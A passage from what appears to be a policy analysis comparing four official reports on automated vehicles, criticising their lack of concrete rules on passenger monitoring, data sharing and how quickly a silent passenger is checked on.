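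The Joint Research Centre's report is the most detailed of the four on attacks and failures. However, Fernández Llorca and Gómez consider continuous monitoring of passengers in highly automated vehicles unnecessary for the proper use of the system, and mention only that it could improve the user experience. Steering and braking don't require such monitoring, but a company that took this position literally would have no reason to check passengers for a medical emergency.

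The UK Government comes closest to usable rules, because it names who should carry out each recommendation and proposes how long to keep location data. It warns regulators not to let companies use privacy as an excuse for withholding safety-critical data. But its paper does not cover the safety of public transport passengers, and it leaves the purposes for which companies may share personal data to later guidance.

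None of the four gives a waiting time, a probability that would justify a call, or a maximum delay before a person checks on a silent passenger. A company could follow all their general principles and still call after ten seconds or an hour. Regulators could set provisional times, as Euro NCAP has done for children, and revise them once companies report how many passengers wake and how many turn out to be ill.
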